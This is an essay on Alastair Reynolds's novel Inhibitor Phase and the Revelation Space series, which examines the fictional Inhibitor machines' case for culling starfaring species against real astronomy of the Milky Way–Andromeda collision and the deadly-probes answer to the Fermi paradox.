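# Alastair Reynolds's Inhibitor Phase and machines that cull emerging civilizations

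## The novel and the series it belongs to

*Inhibitor Phase* is a science fiction novel by the Welsh writer Alastair Reynolds. Gollancz published it in Britain in August 2021, and Orbit published it in the United States that October. It belongs to the Revelation Space series, a future history that Reynolds began in short stories in the 1990s and named after his first novel, *Revelation Space* (2000). In the series, ancient self-replicating machines called Inhibitors destroy any species that starts travelling between the stars. Human characters call them wolves. When *Inhibitor Phase* opens, the wolves have nearly wiped out humanity, and the plot follows a few survivors searching for a weapon that might stop them.

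Reynolds has a doctorate in astronomy and worked at the European Space Agency's technology centre in the Netherlands from 1991 to 2004. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Reynolds, Alastair*, his work there strongly informs his fiction. The first four novels of the series appeared before he left. The same entry calls their premise "in a sense" a response to the Fermi paradox, the tension between how likely alien civilizations seem and the absence of any sign of them. If intelligence arises easily, some civilization should have left traces that astronomers could see, given the age of the galaxy. In the novels, many intelligent species did arise, but the Inhibitors culled them.

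Machines of this kind are self-replicating probes, also called von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever material they find on arrival. Because each copy can do the same, a civilization that launched just one could in principle spread them across the galaxy, and they could keep working long after their makers were gone.

### Where the book falls in the series

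*Inhibitor Phase* continues *Absolution Gap* (2003), published eighteen years earlier. The earlier novel's ending was awkward for a sequel. Most of the book takes place in 2615, 2675 and 2727, and the reviewer Anthony G. Williams places its prologue and epilogue four centuries later. The Kara.Reviews review of *Absolution Gap* places the epilogue "thousands of years" later, which looks like a mistake. In a passage from these framing sections, reproduced by BingeBooks, drones have tended a planet's ring for the four hundred years since people resettled the planet. By then humans have pushed the Inhibitors back and are fleeing something else.

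Reynolds sets *Inhibitor Phase* in the gap, between about 2780 and 2858, so returning readers know from the first page that humanity will survive the wolves. They also know that Lady Arek, who joins the search partway through, survives, because she appears in the frame of the earlier book. For that reason, Patterns in Randomness' *Inhibitor Phase* (2025) describes her apparent death as unconvincing. Readers don't yet know how the survivors manage it or what they lose along the way.

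### The setting

Nobody in these books has a practical way of travelling faster than light. Human starships, called lighthuggers, accelerate at one gravity until they are close to light speed, but a crossing still takes years by the ship's own clocks. Most passengers spend it in a form of suspended animation called reefersleep. The blog SelfAwarePatterns compares the effect to the *Alien* films, where people are always in danger and have no hope of help. Characters can also go to sleep in one century and wake in another, which is how so many of them from the older books are still alive in this one.

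Two pieces of human history matter to the plot. The first is the Conjoiners, a faction that grew out of late twenty-second-century experiments with brain implants and whose members share thoughts over wireless links. Other humans went to war with them. Nevil Clavain, a soldier who fought against them and then changed sides, became one of the main characters of the series. The second is the Melding Plague, a nanotechnological virus that struck in 2510 and wrecked other nanotechnology wherever it spread. It ruined the richest human society of the time, around the planet Yellowstone and its capital, Chasm City.

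The Inhibitors came after the plague, woken by human curiosity. They leave devices as bait, and SuperSummary's *Revelation Space*, a study guide to the first novel, describes one designed to draw inquisitive species close enough for study. Human activity around Resurgam, a remote colony world, attracted their attention, and over the following two centuries they destroyed human civilization. They are hard to hide from because, according to SelfAwarePatterns, they can detect almost anything in space that is warmer than the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang.

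### The story

The narrator, Miguel de Ruyter, leads Sun Hollow, a colony dug into the crust of an airless world named Michaelmas. Hachette UK's *Cover Reveal, Inhibitor Phase* states that he has protected his people for forty years, but the American publisher's page, Hachette Book Group's *Inhibitor Phase*, gives thirty. The novel confirms the second figure. In its opening chapters, which BingeBooks' *Inhibitor Phase* reproduces, de Ruyter counts "five thousand of us" and describes thirty years of trying not to broadcast any sign of human technology. The colonists live poorly. They keep cattle for food and clothing, a child paints a school mural using sticks tipped with animal hair, and pulling a tooth is a serious procedure. De Ruyter's standing has suffered from a coup that he put down badly and an execution that went wrong.

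De Ruyter sets out to destroy a human ship before it can lead the wolves to Sun Hollow, and returns with a woman in a sleep casket who calls herself Glass. She is a Conjoiner who lives apart from the rest of her kind, and she was never a passenger on that ship. She has come to Michaelmas to collect de Ruyter. Her ship, *Scythe*, is far too powerful for the colony to resist, so he leaves his wife and stepdaughter and goes with her.

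Glass wants de Ruyter because of who he used to be. Reviewers on Goodreads reveal that he is really Warren Clavain, Nevil's brother, who fought in the war on Mars more than five hundred years earlier. Jeapes (2022), in *Inhibitor Phase by Alastair Reynolds*, notes that Warren deliberately buried his own memories. They return during the voyage, at first as dreams of a military expedition. Nevil is dead by this time, but he knew something about an alien weapon called the Incantor, and a record of his mind survives in the sea of a planet called Ararat. The Pattern Jugglers, an alien intelligence that stores the memories of those who swim among them, live in that sea, and Glass needs a Clavain to go into the water.

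They go first to Yellowstone. SciFi Mind's *Inhibitor Phase by Alastair Reynolds* gives the fullest account of the route. In what is left of Chasm City they pick up Scorpio, now called Pinky, a hyperpig, one of a people bred from pigs and humans. They also go down into the Swinehouse, where a cult slaughters hyperpigs for meat. They free dozens of the captives and take a Gideon stone, an alien object they will need later to survive enormous pressures. *Scythe* then slows down by flying through the outer layers of a star. On Ararat, de Ruyter enters the sea and recovers what he had forgotten, and the travellers meet a race of human-seal merfolk who may be able to take in the freed pigs.

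The last stop is Charybdis, a gas giant. The remains of the Nestbuilders, an alien species in symbiosis with slug-like creatures, are somewhere inside it. The secret of the Incantor is with those remains, and members of the party die on the way to it.

The novel ends when the travellers have the means to make the weapon, the Incantor, but before anyone uses it. Nobody in the novel knows quite what it will do. One character accepts that using it may have consequences that take centuries to show, but argues for it anyway: "We shall pay for our actions. But we shall have lived". Reynolds gives the outcome elsewhere in the series. Weapons from the Nestbuilders clear the wolves out of human space, and people guard the frontier behind buffer zones. They get some four hundred good years before the greenfly, runaway terraforming machines of human origin, begin breaking up their worlds.

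### How the series grew

By his own account, Reynolds made several false starts on the series, which he did not plan as a sequence with a last volume. In about 1986, as a student in Newcastle, he began a novella for a competition with a prize of around a thousand dollars. It grew too long to enter and he never finished it, but it already had the dead alien race, the archaeologists and the computer inside a neutron star that appear in *Revelation Space*. On his second attempt he wrote three sample chapters. An editor told him he had potential but was not ready, and he agreed. After moving to the Netherlands he started again from scratch on a manual typewriter. He had a draft by early 1994, lost interest in it, and returned to it in 1997. The publisher then kept him waiting for two years, during which he wrote another novel in the same universe that helped to sell the first.

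Reynolds wanted to read large-scale space opera with the grit of 1980s cyberpunk and no faster-than-light travel, and could not find any. He has called the resulting history messy and inconsistent, and for a while he resisted the word "series" because it leads readers to expect a book that resolves everything. The short story "Galactic North", which follows the history to its far end around the year 40,000 and introduces the greenfly, came out in 1999, a year before the first novel.

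Reynolds had set the idea for *Inhibitor Phase* aside for a long time before he wrote it. He says the novel gave him some closure on threads he had been developing across the earlier books, and it does bring back old characters and conclude several of their stories. He has also said that he likes to leave much of the backstory implied, and that each new story is harder to fit with what he has already established. He has not ruled out returning to this universe, but he has no plans to.

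### Reception

Of roughly 7,500 Goodreads ratings of *Inhibitor Phase*, 79% are four or five stars. SciFi Mind called the novel magnificent. Gareth D. Jones, reviewing it for SFcrowsnest in August 2021, found the tension constant and described the book as "a giant, interstellar puzzle". Jeapes thought it was possibly the most accessible novel in the series, though sometimes talky. For him, the defining moment of the novel's values came in a section called "Triage", when a cybernetic spaceship shows unasked-for mercy to a group of non-humans after half a book of cold calculation about who can be saved.

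*Publishers Weekly* was less enthusiastic. Its review, reprinted on the Apple Books page for *Inhibitor Phase*, praises the prose but calls the book "uneven", the science implausible in places and the ending "underwhelming". Several Goodreads reviewers are harsher. One compares the book to a theme park where the characters are carried from ride to ride collecting magical objects, and asks why the survivors of an extermination are cannibal cults rather than prepared, organized groups. The objection about the survivors is a good one. Sun Hollow has lasted thirty years through strict discipline about heat, radio and engine exhaust, and if survival requires such discipline, it is odd that the Swinehouse still exists.

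The complaint most relevant to the Inhibitors is that they largely disappear from the novel. After one encounter early in the journey, they hardly threaten the travellers again, and the dangers on Ararat and Charybdis are mostly of other kinds. Jones plainly did not mind, but another Goodreads reviewer identifies the cause, which is that Glass's ship, *Scythe*, can go nearly anywhere without the Inhibitors noticing. The opening chapters are frightening because any stray signal could kill everyone in Sun Hollow, and the heroes no longer face that danger once they have the ship.

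Readers who came for revelations about the machines were also disappointed. SelfAwarePatterns enjoyed the novel a great deal but felt teased with information that never arrives, and a Goodreads admirer remarks that Reynolds barely gives us a glimpse of the wolves. The story offers very little explanation of why they kill. De Ruyter thinks of them constantly in the opening chapters, as pursuers and as possible setters of traps, without wondering what they want. In *Alastair Reynolds* (2022), Resolute Reader writes, "Their motivation is unknown". Other reviewers name a purpose but disagree about what it is. SciFi Mind says the machines target advanced technology, Jeapes says sentient civilization, and SelfAwarePatterns says "apparently" any intelligence beyond a certain level, while Hachette UK's announcement describes them as out to exterminate life itself. These descriptions would probably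 agree better if Reynolds had spelled out the purpose in the story.

The book includes a historical note and a glossary for newcomers, with a good deal of background from the earlier books. Readers who want a fuller account of the machines' reasoning have to go back to *Redemption Ark* (2002). There, the reasoning is based on the Dawn War, a conflict among the galaxy's first civilizations about a billion years ago, and on a collision with the Andromeda galaxy about three billion years from now.

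## Why the Inhibitors kill, premise by premise

In *Redemption Ark*, the Inhibitors explain themselves through a captive, Galiana, the founder of the Conjoiners. She met the machines on a long voyage of exploration outside human space. SciFi Mind's *Redemption Ark by Alastair Reynolds* describes how they boarded her ship as small black cubes, joined into larger units and killed the crew. They spared Galiana, who was in a reefersleep casket, and entered her mind. When her ship came home she asked to die, but Skade, a powerful Conjoiner, kept her in suspended animation in case someone could free her. Towards the end of the novel, Nevil Clavain, who loved her, and Felka, who may be his daughter, talk to the machines inside her head. The machines tell them why they kill and ask Clavain to stand down.

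### From the Dawn War to the plan

The story starts about a billion years ago, when the galaxy was full of starfaring civilizations. They fought over scarce resources in the Dawn War, which destroyed most of them. In *Absolution Gap (spoilers!)*, a reader's notes keyed to the novels' chapters, RJK traces the Inhibitors to one group of survivors. They began as warm-blooded land animals, turned themselves into a hybrid of organism and machine, and left purely mechanical heirs. At some point they worked out that the Andromeda galaxy would collide with the Milky Way and decided to prepare for it.

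Reynolds spreads their case over several chapters and a conversation. Reconstructed as an argument, it runs like this:

1. The Milky Way and Andromeda will collide in about three billion years.
2. The collision will endanger life throughout the galaxy.
3. Moving stars can limit the harm, but only under a single manager.
4. Starfaring species would obstruct that work, and nobody could contain them later.
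5. Killing them now is therefore justified.

SciFi Mind gives a different motive. In its review, the Dawn War convinced the machines' ancestors that intelligent life would survive only if nobody gained enough power to fight such a war again. The two accounts are compatible, since the war is also the machines' evidence that rival species can't share a galaxy, but they differ on when the killing should end. A ban on dangerous power would have to last forever, while in RJK's reading of the novel the machines mean to hold life back only until the collision is over.

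### When the galaxies meet

Astronomers have known since 1913 that Andromeda is approaching, but when Reynolds was writing they could not measure its sideways motion, which determines whether the two galaxies hit or miss. Three billion years was a fair estimate for the collision at the time. In *The Collision Between The Milky Way And Andromeda*, Cox and Loeb (2007) simulated the encounter and expected a collision within a few billion years. Centauri Dreams' *A Galactic Collision, and the Sun's Future* (2007) reported their dates as a first close pass in two billion years and a complete merger about three billion years later. After Hubble measurements showed that the sideways motion was small, NASA (2012) announced that the galaxies would collide head-on in four billion years.

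That forecast now looks less certain. For *Apocalypse When?* (2024), published in *Nature Astronomy* in 2025, Sawala, Delhomelle and colleagues ran many thousands of simulations, varying the galaxies' masses, positions and motions within measurement error. They also included the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy whose gravity pulls the Milky Way sideways out of Andromeda's path. In nearly half the runs, the Milky Way and Andromeda did not merge within ten billion years. In the rest, the median merger date was 7.6 billion years from now. The University of Helsinki's *No certainty about the predicted Milky Way* puts the chance of a direct collision in the next four to five billion years at 2%.

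Estimates have since moved back towards a merger. In *The Fate of the Milky Way-Andromeda System*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same method with a corrected measurement of Andromeda's sideways speed, about 47 kilometres per second instead of the 76 used by Sawala's team. They found a 90% chance of a merger within ten billion years, with a first close pass after about 5.3 billion years and the merger after about 6.5. With the new speed, the Large Magellanic Cloud makes a merger more likely. The speed is still uncertain enough that the chance of a merger could be anywhere from 65% to 100%.

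The newest study, *The Influence of Hubble Expansion on the Future Merger* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), includes the expansion of the universe, which most earlier simulations left out. In all 108 of its simulations, the galaxies made their first close pass in roughly four to five billion years. Expansion made little difference when Andromeda's sideways speed was low, but at high speeds it delayed the merger and in some runs prevented it.

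So the machines' date is probably at least a billion years too early, and a merger is likely but not certain. I doubt either mistake matters much to their case, because a later merger would still give them a deadline. Sawala told Physics World (2025) that the galaxies will very probably merge, even if it takes tens of billions of years. Machines that can move stars could surely measure Andromeda's drift better than a human space telescope can.

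Their decision to commit so early is harder to defend. If they made the forecast soon after the Dawn War, they were predicting events four billion years ahead. They would also have had to foresee the arrival of the Large Magellanic Cloud, which most astronomers think is only now making its first pass by the Milky Way. Wu and colleagues found that the cloud's influence can raise or lower the chance of a merger by as much as 50 percentage points, depending on how Andromeda is moving.

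### What a collision would do to living things

Stars are so small compared with the gaps between them that two galaxies can pass through each other with hardly any stars touching. Suppose 100 billion Sun-like stars each travel 10,000 parsecs (about 33,000 light years) through the other galaxy, and that it holds 0.1 stars per cubic parsec, roughly the density near the Sun. Two such stars touch if their centres come within two solar radii of each other, so each star has a target area of about 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ square parsecs. The expected number of collisions is

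10¹¹ stars × 0.1 per cubic parsec × 10⁴ parsecs × 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ square parsecs ≈ 0.6.

Gravity raises the figure by bending passing stars towards each other. It multiplies the figure by 1 + (u/v)², where v is the speed at which the stars approach and u is the speed they would reach if they fell together from rest, about 620 kilometres per second for two Suns. *What will happen if the Milky Way and Andromeda galaxies collide?* (Plait, 2026) gives the galaxies' speed as about a million kilometres per hour, or 280 kilometres per second. That makes the factor about six and the total about four collisions. The crowded centres of the galaxies would add more, but far too few to threaten life everywhere.

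Near misses are more common. On the same assumptions, about two stars in a million would have another star pass closer to them than Jupiter is to the Sun. That is some 200,000 planetary systems, and in many of them the passing star might disturb the planets' orbits. This would be a catastrophe for anyone living there, but more than 99.999% of systems would have no such encounter.

If the collision endangers life on a large scale, the danger has to come from something else. One candidate is the upheaval in the stars' orbits. Cox and Loeb found that the Sun would most likely end up more than 30,000 parsecs from the centre of the merged galaxy, nearly four times as far out as it is now. But a star takes its planets with it, and a planet that keeps its sun can still support life in the outskirts.

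Gas is more of a worry, because gas clouds do run into each other. A merger can squeeze them into a burst of new stars, the heaviest of which soon explode as supernovae. A supernova seriously harms a living planet only within a few tens of light years, so a starburst would be deadly in patches. Both galaxies have already turned most of their gas into stars, which limits the size of the burst. Some of the remaining gas could fall towards the black holes at the two centres and produce intense radiation. That could strip or damage the atmospheres of planets near the centre, but the radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so planets far out in the disc would get much less.

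The Milky Way has already absorbed tens of smaller galaxies, and its last major merger was ten billion years ago, according to the University of Helsinki. That was long before the Earth formed, so it is weak evidence about how well life survives a merger, but it shows that a galaxy can still produce living planets afterwards. The ageing Sun will probably have made the Earth uninhabitable before any future merger is complete.

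The claim that a galactic merger would kill life on most worlds is the weakest part of the machines' case. A merger could kill life on a great many worlds, but nothing in the astronomy suggests that it would do so on most of them. For the claim to hold, the machines would have to know of some danger that human astronomers don't.

### Why only one manager

Moving a star is physically possible but slow. If the Sun could send all its light out in one direction, the recoil would speed it up by about 20 kilometres per second over a billion years, and it would travel around 10,000 parsecs in that time. That is far enough to carry an inhabited system out of a dangerous region, but because the process is so slow, the machines have reason to start early unless they have a much stronger engine. According to an early Wikipedia article on the Inhibitors, keeping life on a few planets makes the job easier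 because fewer systems need moving.

The claim that only one party can run the project is much weaker. Stars pull on each other, so two groups moving them according to different plans could undo each other's work. But several species could avoid this by following a shared plan. The machines think species won't cooperate, based on the Dawn War. Since then, they have destroyed species after species as each began to travel between the stars, so they have had little chance to find out whether any have learned to cooperate.

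Events elsewhere in the series offer evidence both for and against cooperation. RJK infers a loose alliance between the Nestbuilders, the worm-like Grubs and a species called the Jumper Clowns, who have shared technology for controlling gravity and sending signals. That looks like cooperation that has survived very harsh conditions. But according to the same notes, the Grubs and others exterminate species that draw too much attention from the Inhibitors. Humans also compete with one another. In *Redemption Ark*, Clavain, Skade and the starship officer Ilia Volyova compete for one cache of weapons that might be used against the Inhibitors, even though the Inhibitors are already at work around Resurgam.

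### Why not wait

The machines have a stronger case when they argue that delay makes the problem worse. The Milky Way's disc is about 100,000 light years across. A species spreading at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in ten million years, which is one three-hundredth of the time left before the machines' date for the collision. If the machines waited until the species was in the way, they would face it in every part of the galaxy.

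Later events in the series give the Inhibitors' reasoning some support. RJK notes that the greenfly, humanity's runaway terraforming machines, can apparently spread only because the Inhibitors are no longer there to stop them. To the Inhibitors, this is what happens when a species is spared. But the greenfly are a better argument against self-replicating machines, which include the Inhibitors themselves, than against starfaring species.

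Even if the machines have to act early, they don't have to kill. They could confine a species to its home system by destroying its starships and leave its planets alone. *Redemption Ark* suggests that they used to do something closer to this and turned to extermination as their performance declined. Humans later contain the wolves in much the same way, behind buffer zones.

### Counting the lives

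Suppose all of that is granted, and the only question left is whether the killing is worth it. A simple count gives an idea of what the machines would have to believe. Say that suppression costs the galaxy a certain number of lives in every year before the collision, and that if it averts a lasting catastrophe, it saves the same number in every year afterwards. Let q be the chance that it does avert one, and T the number of years for which life would then continue. Suppression pays only if

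q × T > 3 billion years.

Life would have to continue for more than 6 billion years after the collision if q = 0.5, and for more than 30 billion if q = 0.1.

q ought to be low because it depends on several things being true at once. The galaxies have to merge, the merger has to be ruinous to life across the galaxy, and the machines' plan has to prevent the ruin where a gentler one would fail. Wu and colleagues put the chance of a merger at 90%, and a one in ten chance that a merger is ruinous is a generous assumption. Even if the plan is certain to work, q is then only 0.09, and T has to exceed 33 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe.

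T could be far larger than that, which would weaken this objection to the machines' reasoning. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and if life could last a trillion years after the collision, a q of 0.3% would be enough. If the future is long enough, this method can justify almost any slaughter in the present, and I take that as a reason to distrust the method.

The count also depends on some large assumptions:

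- A life counts the same whenever it is lived, and a life that a cull prevents counts the same as a life that it ends.
- The species that the machines destroy would otherwise have flourished. If they would have fought another Dawn War, suppression costs less than the formula says.
- Lives are lost before the collision at the same rate as they are saved after it. If the loss is twice as fast, T has to be twice as long.
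- The killing starts today. Judged from the Dawn War, the plan involves four billion years of suppression, and at q = 0.5 the threshold rises from 6 billion years to 8 billion.

Many people would object to weighing the victims of a cull against the people it is meant to benefit, who don't exist yet. The victims are people who have agreed to nothing and mostly threaten nobody. Ordinary morality lets someone kill an attacker when the danger is close and nothing milder will stop it. A species that has just launched its first starship is billions of years away from obstructing anything, and most of its members will never leave home.

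A defender of the machines could answer that even people who take rights seriously often allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake. But such exceptions usually require the killer to have tried everything else, and the Inhibitors have not. They can evidently talk, since they talk to Clavain. They could tell each new species about the collision and ask it to help, or at least to stay at home. Instead, Clavain hears about the plan after the attack on Resurgam has begun.

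### Clavain refuses

Clavain turns the machines down. He isn't convinced that the catastrophe they predict will happen, and he has a good case on the astronomy. He also thinks they are wearing out, so humanity may have a chance that earlier species never had. Hachette India's *Redemption Ark* likewise describes machines that began to fail after hundreds of millions of years. Their decline matters a good deal to Clavain as a soldier because it means he might win, but it doesn't show that their plan is wrong.

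RJK notes that Clavain also suspects the machines' extreme brutality is a result of their decline, and that they were never meant to be so destructive. If he is right, the argument they give him has a more serious problem, because it defends a plan they no longer carry out. Someone could accept every premise about the collision and still conclude that these machines, in their present state, ought to be stopped.

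His refusal fits what he did earlier in the book. Skade wanted him to help the Conjoiners escape, but he defected when he realized that she and her allies meant to leave the rest of humanity to the wolves. In both cases, someone with a long view asks him to abandon a large number of living people, and he refuses.

### De Ruyter's ship

De Ruyter makes the opposite choice at the start of *Inhibitor Phase*, when he sets out to destroy a human ship to keep Sun Hollow hidden. The people aboard have done nothing to him. They are dangerous because something might notice them travelling between the stars, and the Inhibitors kill humans for a similar reason, so his mission can be read as a small cull. By a simple count of lives, he is justified if the ship carries fewer people than the 5,000 in his colony multiplied by the chance that the ship would give them away. The objection about the victims'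 rights also applies to him.

De Ruyter has a better case than the machines. The danger to Sun Hollow is immediate, and he has good reason to believe in it, since the wolves have already destroyed most of humanity. Nobody has ever seen a collision between galaxies wipe out the life in them. De Ruyter also expects to bear the consequences of his decision himself, since Hachette UK calls the mission "one-way".

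## Culling machines as an answer to the Fermi paradox

A galaxy controlled by the Inhibitors would look quiet from Earth, as ours does. Scientists have considered killer machines a possible explanation for this quiet since at least 1983. The idea grew out of an argument about harmless probes.

### Why probes should already be here

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that if other civilizations existed, some of them would have reached the Earth by now, so their absence suggests that there are none. A few years later the physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the case by proposing self-replicating probes, which would answer the usual objection that nobody could afford a probe for every star. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes his argument that the makers pay only for the first few probes, because once one has copied itself in another planetary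 system, the rest cost nothing. Tipler also suggested that a probe could get attention when it arrived by putting a "Drink Coca-Cola" sign a thousand miles across into orbit.

Suppose a probe flies 10 light years at a tenth of the speed of light and then spends 1,000 years building copies, which fly on in turn. Each hop takes 100 years of travel and 1,000 of building. Crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light years takes 10,000 hops:

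10,000 × 1,100 years = 11 million years.

That crossing time is roughly 1% of the billion years since the Dawn War. The probes would spend most of it building copies, so faster ships would hardly help. Even if each stop lasted 10,000 years, the crossing would take only about 100 million years. Producing enough probes isn't difficult either, because if each one makes two copies, the thirty-seventh generation outnumbers the galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars.

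In *Fermi's Paradox*, a review of the proposed solutions, Ćirković (2009) gives a range of 1 to 100 million years for filling the galaxy. He also notes that the median age of Earth-like planets is about 6.4 billion years, so half of them are older than the Earth by nearly two billion years or more.

### From the Berserkers to "The Great Silence"

Tipler concluded that no extraterrestrial civilizations exist. The deadly probes hypothesis shares most of his reasoning, but holds that somebody did build the probes and that the probes killed everyone else. It is also called the berserker hypothesis, after the stories Fred Saberhagen began publishing in 1963 about ancient war machines that have outlived their makers and still destroy any life they find.

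The astronomer and novelist David Brin brought the idea into the scientific debate. In *The Great Silence*, Brin (1983) compared the available explanations and asked whether each was "non-exclusive", meaning that it doesn't depend on many species independently doing the same thing. Nuclear war does badly on this test. It might destroy most civilizations, but to explain the silence it would have to destroy all of them independently. Deadly probes do well because only one species needs to build them. An online summary of the paper, *The 'Great Silence'*, gives the example of one species in 10,000 being paranoid or xenophobic. If that species builds the machines, they can destroy all the others soon after each discovers radio.

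Brin found only two hypotheses that fitted both the observations and this test. The other was "ecological holocaust", in which an early wave of colonists used up the resources of the planets it settled and left a wasteland. Science Frontiers quotes him as calling both "depressing to consider".

The hypothesis passes Brin's test but could still be unlikely, because it requires someone to build the machines and the machines to work almost without a lapse for as long as the silence has lasted. Ćirković describes two ways they might arise, as deliberate weapons or as harmless probes that became dangerous through a copying error. The Inhibitors match neither description very well, since they are the heirs of the species that made them and are still following a plan.

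### What Reynolds changed

In Brin's scenario, using radio is enough to get a species killed. The Inhibitors, by contrast, normally leave a species alone as long as it stays in its own planetary system. Once it leaves, they exterminate it on all its planets and can destroy the planets if that fails, according to the fan wiki TV Tropes.

A starship is a sensible thing to watch for because it is very hard to hide. If its exhaust is light, the power it needs equals its mass times its acceleration times the speed of light. A million-tonne ship accelerating at one gravity would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, some seventeen times the power of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

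Heat is a harder signal to use. A surface at room temperature radiates about 130 million times as much per square metre as the cosmic microwave background, so machines as sensitive as SelfAwarePatterns describes would certainly detect a colony, but also every rock that a star has warmed. To find a place like Sun Hollow, they would have to distinguish its waste heat from the ordinary warmth of the ground above it.

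They also set traps near objects that explorers will want to visit, which saves them a lot of searching. *Revelation Space* is about one of these traps. The archaeologist Dan Sylveste is digging up the remains of the Amarantin, a birdlike people of the planet Resurgam. Something annihilated their civilization 900,000 years ago, "just as it was on the verge of discovering space flight", according to the publisher's description. Sylveste doesn't believe the timing was a coincidence. Hades, the neutron star with a computer inside it, is at the edge of the same planetary system, and a world called Cerberus orbits it.

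SuperSummary points out that the human characters are repeating, step by step, the investigations that set off the Amarantin extinction. The log of an earlier ship, the *Lorean*, records its crew's decision to go closer to Cerberus, which then destroyed the ship. Some of the Amarantin had escaped by sealing themselves inside regions of distorted spacetime that humans call Shrouds. SuperSummary describes how they also exploit curiosity, planting a lure in the mind of a human explorer, Lascaille, to draw the next inquisitive species inward.

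Resurgam's star, Delta Pavonis, is a real star about 20 light years from the Sun. Without the cull, the Amarantin would have reached the Earth in a little over 2,000 years at the pace of the example above. By the time Sylveste started digging, they could have spread across 8,000 light years.

The Amarantin are an awkward example of the rule about staying at home, though, because they were hardly a starfaring species if they had barely reached space. This could happen because the trap was placed where they could set it off without leaving their own system. That placement makes the machines more effective, but it also means that a species can't count on being safe because it has no starships.

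### Why they haven't attacked the Earth

The obvious objection is that humanity is still alive. Sandberg and Armstrong (2013) argued in *Hunters in the dark*, a poster for a Royal Astronomical Society meeting, that probes able to destroy civilizations elsewhere would very probably have destroyed humanity too, even if they replicated slowly.

Distance is a poor explanation for why the machines haven't attacked us, because after a billion years they have had time to leave a watcher in every planetary system, including this one. Distance would matter if they had to come from other stars. A machine that picked up a radio broadcast from *d* light years away and came at a tenth of light speed would arrive 11*d* years after the broadcast. Humans have used powerful transmitters for about a century, so an attack could have arrived only from within 9 light years, a region that contains a handful of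 stars.

Machines that attack only after a civilization builds starships would better explain why they have not attacked us, and one could be watching from the asteroid belt now. But they would explain less of the silence, because civilizations that never build starships would survive, and we should be able to detect signals from some of them.

The seriousness of this problem depends on how long species remain detectable. Suppose a new technological species appears in the galaxy every 100,000 years, or 10,000 species in a billion years. If each is detectable for 1,000 years before it builds a starship, the average number detectable at any time is 0.01, and astronomers should expect silence. But if one species in ten stays at home for good and lasts 10 million years, there would be about ten of them in the galaxy today, all much older than humanity. To explain the silence, Reynolds's version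 has to assume that such species are very rare, short-lived or silent. This brings back the kind of assumption Brin wanted to avoid, because it concerns the independent choices of many species.

### One escape

The speed at which probes spread also makes the Inhibitors' task harder, because a single species that they miss could fill the galaxy in 11 million years. If there are 10,000 species, a failure rate of one in 10,000 gives the Inhibitors only a 37% chance of catching them all. A 90% chance requires a failure rate of about one in 100,000.

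The Inhibitors can go after a species that escapes their first attack, and a species that escapes by hiding, as the surviving Amarantin did, doesn't break the galaxy's silence. The main danger to them is a species that can fight back. Humanity becomes one when it acquires the Nestbuilders' weapons, and for the next few centuries the galaxy in the novels is no longer silent.

Other galaxies are more of a problem for the explanation. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that civilizations from millions of galaxies could have reached this one by now. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), half the visible universe would be full by today if one star in 100 quadrillion had launched probes travelling at a tenth of light speed. That is one launch for every million galaxies, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy.

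The Inhibitors operate in the Milky Way. They could perhaps destroy visitors from other galaxies, but they can't explain why those galaxies look untouched. Ćirković notes that surveys of other galaxies have found no civilization using energy on the scale of a whole galaxy. Each galaxy may have its own cullers, or starfaring life may be rare everywhere, in which case cullers aren't needed to explain the Milky Way's silence.

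The machines' own engineering might also be visible from a long way off. A cull would be easy to miss. If one happens every 100,000 years and the destruction is visible for a century, the chance that light from one is reaching the Earth now is one in a thousand. Moving stars to prepare for the galaxy's collision with Andromeda would be much harder to miss, because a star pushed along by its own redirected light would look odd for hundreds of millions of years.

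### Copying errors and mutant probes

Machines that copy themselves for a billion years must do so accurately. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argued that copying errors would stop most probes early. A slightly faulty probe builds a slightly worse one, which takes longer to copy itself and makes still worse copies. In his simple model, a probe's working condition after *n* generations is *q*ⁿ, and it can no longer reproduce once this falls below 10%. With a loss of 5% per generation (*q* = 0.95) and stars 5 light years apart, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years, the next 100 take another 114,000, and the expansion never gets beyond 225 light years.

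Living cells copy themselves accurately enough to keep their errors stable, and Kowald accepts that a careful engineer could build a probe that did the same. But he argues that nobody would bother, because the builders would live for a few thousand years at most, would want results from nearby stars while they were alive, and would choose quick replication over perfect replication.

That may be true of explorers, but the Inhibitors' makers were planning billions of years ahead and had good reason to bother, though even their machines eventually wear out. To cross the galaxy in hops of 5 light years, Kowald's probes would have to lose no more than about 0.01% per generation, and lasting a billion years would require an even lower loss rate.

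Another possibility is that errors turn some probes into predators of other probes. If the predators kept numbers down, that might explain why nobody has seen any. To test this, Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated a network of 500 stars in the part of the galaxy best suited to life. He started with both kinds of probe at one star and let them spread along the links. At each star the numbers of prey, *R*, and predators, *P*, follow a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits:

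d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *aRP* + arrivals − departures

d*P*/d*t* = *eRP* − *mP* + arrivals − departures

Here *b* is the birth rate of the prey, *K* the number of prey a system can support, *a* the rate at which predators destroy them, *e* the rate at which predators multiply by feeding, and *m* the predators' death rate.

In the basic run, both populations rose and fell in cycles of about 9 million years and then settled down. When Forgan varied the prey's birth rate from star to star, the cycles continued. Prey survived in large numbers throughout, so he rejected predation as a solution. With his values and no migration, the equations balance at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star. Each star could support 20,000 prey, so the predators remove 95% of the possible prey but still leave some at every star.

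Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, thought that even this made predation look too effective, because a mutant probe with no other probes to consume could presumably still mine asteroids. When they added that second source of material, the mutants drove the original probes to extinction and then multiplied about as fast as probes that had never mutated. Predation limited the total number of probes only when the mutants depended on other probes for material.

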